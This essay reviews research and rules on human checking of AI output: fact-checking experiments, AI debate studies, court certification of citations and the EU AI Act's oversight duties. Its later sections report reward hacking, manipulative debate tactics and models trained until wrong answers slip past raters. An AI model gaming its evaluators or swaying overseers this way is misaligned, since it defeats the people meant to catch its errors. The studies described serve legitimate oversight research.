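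A person who checks AI-written criticisms mostly has to throw out the bad ones, which still takes expertise. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. Those points give a specialist a useful second opinion, but an editor who doesn't know the field couldn't easily tell which ones, about two in ten, were wrong.

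Another option is to split the work into parts small enough to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The participants were right 75.1% of the time. An AI fact-checker that divided each sentence into separate claims and searched the web for evidence on each was right 87.7% of the time.

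People did better than the AI on the sentences it was least confident about. The researchers therefore used the majority vote of several people for the 280 least certain of the 1,918 sentences and accepted the AI's verdict on the rest. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the AI had found.

On those 280 sentences, individuals were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with search results and quoted evidence. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did better if the AI was right and significantly worse if it was wrong. Similarly, AI explanations led people to accept wrong answers in the CSIRO experiment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

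In a later round, the more practised pool of raters reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set without help. Showing them the evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. The form of help that works best at the start of a project could therefore be harmful by the end.

Splitting a report into sentences for people to check also multiplies the work. Jain and colleagues' first group made about 25 judgments an hour, and the analysis used 5.5 judgments per sentence. At that rate, a 100-sentence report would take nearly 22 hours of human time. People who each check a single sentence also can't notice what the whole report leaves out.

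### Debate in front of non-experts

Debate could help with omissions. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than lying convincingly. If one system cites an article that doesn't exist, the other can point to the journal's table of contents, and the person has to open only one page. If one leaves out the largest trial, the other can name it.

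Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate with 68 people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates that cited sources. With a single AI adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser didn't help. Accuracy started low partly by design, since about half of the judges held a false belief about the topic.

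Chance would give 50%, so 57.6% is not much to rely on. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, for which the margin of error would be about ten points either way. The debates clearly moved people in the right direction, but individual judges may have ended up no better than chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave a more useful 65.3%.

The single adviser in both experiments argued for a wrong answer half of the time, so its accuracy was easy to beat. A real chatbot is usually right more often. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a tougher test, in which 192 participants questioned an older AI model about medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's initial answer was right on three of every four questions. Participants' final answers were right 71% of the time,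 so they would have done better by accepting every initial answer.

People who first saw the AI's arguments for both options scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the advantage was clear only when the AI was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the AI's answers online became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones.

| Study | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help | What people had to do |
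|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | Follow and question a debate, about 11 minutes per claim |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | Read a short debate on an unfamiliar topic |
| Recchia and colleagues | 55% (all participants) | 73% | Read both arguments and question the AI, about 7 minutes |
| Jain and colleagues | 69.3% | 73.3% | Judge one sentence using quoted evidence |

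The questions differ too much to rank the methods. None of these groups scored much above 73%, although most tasks were a choice between two answers. In the study by Jain and colleagues, showing people two opposing AI arguments about a sentence made no clear difference.

Debaters can also sway people with devices such as jargon, extra length or faulty reasoning. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. When one side used such devices, judges shifted towards it by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The study used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may mislead people less.

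Training could bring out such tricks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve maths problems that a weaker AI judged. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as Wen and colleagues had feared. Adding an opposing critic largely prevented this and raised the best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, until the researchers limited it to 150 words.

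That evidence is encouraging for debate, but it involved no human judges, and AI judges have their own weaknesses. Carro and colleagues found that debate significantly helped one AI judge, GPT-5.2, but did not reliably help most of the others when they had no assigned beliefs. In 14 of 20 setups in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

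### Rules that make a person responsible

Courts and legislatures have mostly chosen to make someone responsible for the text. Since 1 December 2024, anyone in Ontario who files a factum, the written argument in a case, has had to include a signed certificate. According to Mondaq's *New Legislative Changes to Ontario's Rules of Civil Procedure*, the filer must be satisfied that every authority cited is authentic. Mondaq's *Amendments to Regulation 194* explains that the filing lawyer, or someone the lawyer authorises, makes the statement.

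A lawyer could truthfully certify that a cited case exists even if it has nothing to do with the argument. In April 2026, a US appeals court went further in *United States v. Farris*. Calvert reports that the court held that lawyers have an ethical duty to verify both the citations and the propositions they submit, whatever tools they use.

The Canadian Federal Court's notice *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) requires any document that contains AI-generated content to say so in its first paragraph. This declaration is "only intended to notify the Court and parties". The court also expects people to check AI content, according to Mondaq's *Updated Federal Court Notice on the Use of AI Generated Content*, but the declaration doesn't show whether anyone did.

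Hardly anyone complies with the Federal Court of Canada's requirement to declare AI use. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* reports that Chief Justice Paul Crampton told Law360 Canada that "unfortunately, we haven't had that many" declarations. The court had already promised not to hold a declaration against the person who made it. By September 2025, its *Artificial Intelligence* page was directing parties to a video about compliance.

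*Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, a post on Barry Sookman's website, argues that there is little reason to require a declaration if a person has properly verified the text. A declaration could still help a clerk decide which filings to check first. But people who read court notices closely enough to declare their AI use are probably also more likely to check their citations, so a clerk who looked only at declared documents might miss most of the fake citations.

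Macintosh Zheng (2026), a former litigator, doubts that either rule solves the problem. In *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, he counts 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and early March 2026 in which courts flagged non-existent cases. People without lawyers had filed the material in 78.4% of those decisions. Someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases will sign a certificate in good faith.

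Macintosh Zheng's argument is sound, although he is building a citation-checking tool and so has an interest in the conclusion. His counts can't show whether Ontario's certificate works. They rose from seven decisions in 2024 to 80 in 2025, but they cover 42 courts and tribunals across Canada, and judges may have become better at noticing fakes.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. High-risk uses include grading students, deciding who gets public benefits, and helping judges research the law. The rules don't cover a lawyer who drafts a brief with an ordinary chatbot.

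According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, so it is too early to judge Article 14 by its results. But the requirement to stay aware of overreliance looks weak, because Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the AI could mislead them, and many still made mistakes by following it.

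Under Article 50, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date.

The exemption doesn't specify what a reviewer has to do. Wired's article about Minecraft weddings had an editor but no proper fact-check, and a similar article in Europe might still qualify for the exemption. If so, readers would see no label because of a review that couldn't have caught the fabrication.

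In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies require. The policies can therefore make faulty systems seem acceptable by putting someone nominally in charge. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works.

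The best argument for holding writers liable is that liability gives them a reason to check, and they can usually do so at the lowest cost. Whether checking saves them money depends on the penalty and the chance of getting caught. With the best GPT-4o release in the Princeton test, finding one invented case would take nearly seven hours, or about $2,000 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. With a fine of only $5,000 per invented case, checking would save money if the chance of getting caught was above about 41%. At GPT-5.1's higher error rate, finding one would cost about $380, so a chance of 8% would be enough.

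Lawyers who miss errors in AI-written text risk more than a fine. Calvert reports that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let the Florida lawyer T. Michael Morgan appear in a case. A federal judge had sanctioned Morgan the year before over motions that cited eight non-existent cases. Mistakes keep appearing despite such penalties, but this doesn't show that penalties have no effect, because lawyers' use of AI may also have grown.

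Liability works best when the person checking is able to find the error. A lawyer with a legal database can find out whether a case exists, and a penalty makes the lawyer more likely to look. Green's objection applies most strongly to someone like a benefits officer who sees only a risk score and has five minutes for each file. That officer can't discover that the score is wrong, whatever the penalty, so making the officer responsible mainly determines who takes the blame. It could also make others less careful, just as each reader of a court brief may assume that another has checked it.

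### What carries over to AI training

The failures in schools, newsrooms and peer review are a poor guide to how often paid raters miss errors, because in many of those cases nobody checked. A reviewer who never opens the reference list will miss every invented source, even those they would have caught by looking. Raters are paid to check, and a developer can have several people judge the same answer.

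Developers can also plant errors and count how many the raters catch. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into AI-written code and describe each one, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. Planting errors also makes them more common, which should help raters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A newspaper could test its editors in a similar way, but few do.

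Planted errors may differ from the errors a model makes itself. The bugs that contractors inserted for McAleese and colleagues were more severe on average, and harder for people to catch, than those raters had found in ordinary AI answers. A rater's score on one kind of error may therefore not predict their score on the other.

Limits of time and knowledge do carry over to oversight schemes. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had the kinds of jobs this evidence covers. On the reading questions, they earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one, but they still approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers after the model was trained.

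Checking a model's answers during training is harder in one respect than checking text in a school or office. An invented reference in a student's essay usually got there by accident, whereas training comes close to testing thousands of versions of an answer to see which ones get past the raters. In the task-specific version of the reading experiment, evaluators rejected 59% of wrong answers before the model went through this training and only 35% afterwards. A developer who measured the raters only at the start would have greatly overestimated how many wrong answers they caught later.

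The remedy is to keep testing raters on the current model's own errors, but someone has to know which answers are wrong. Kenton and colleagues chose maths problems because they could compare every final answer with a known one. For a long review of the medical literature, specialists would first have to establish the truth, and could probably do so for only a small sample.
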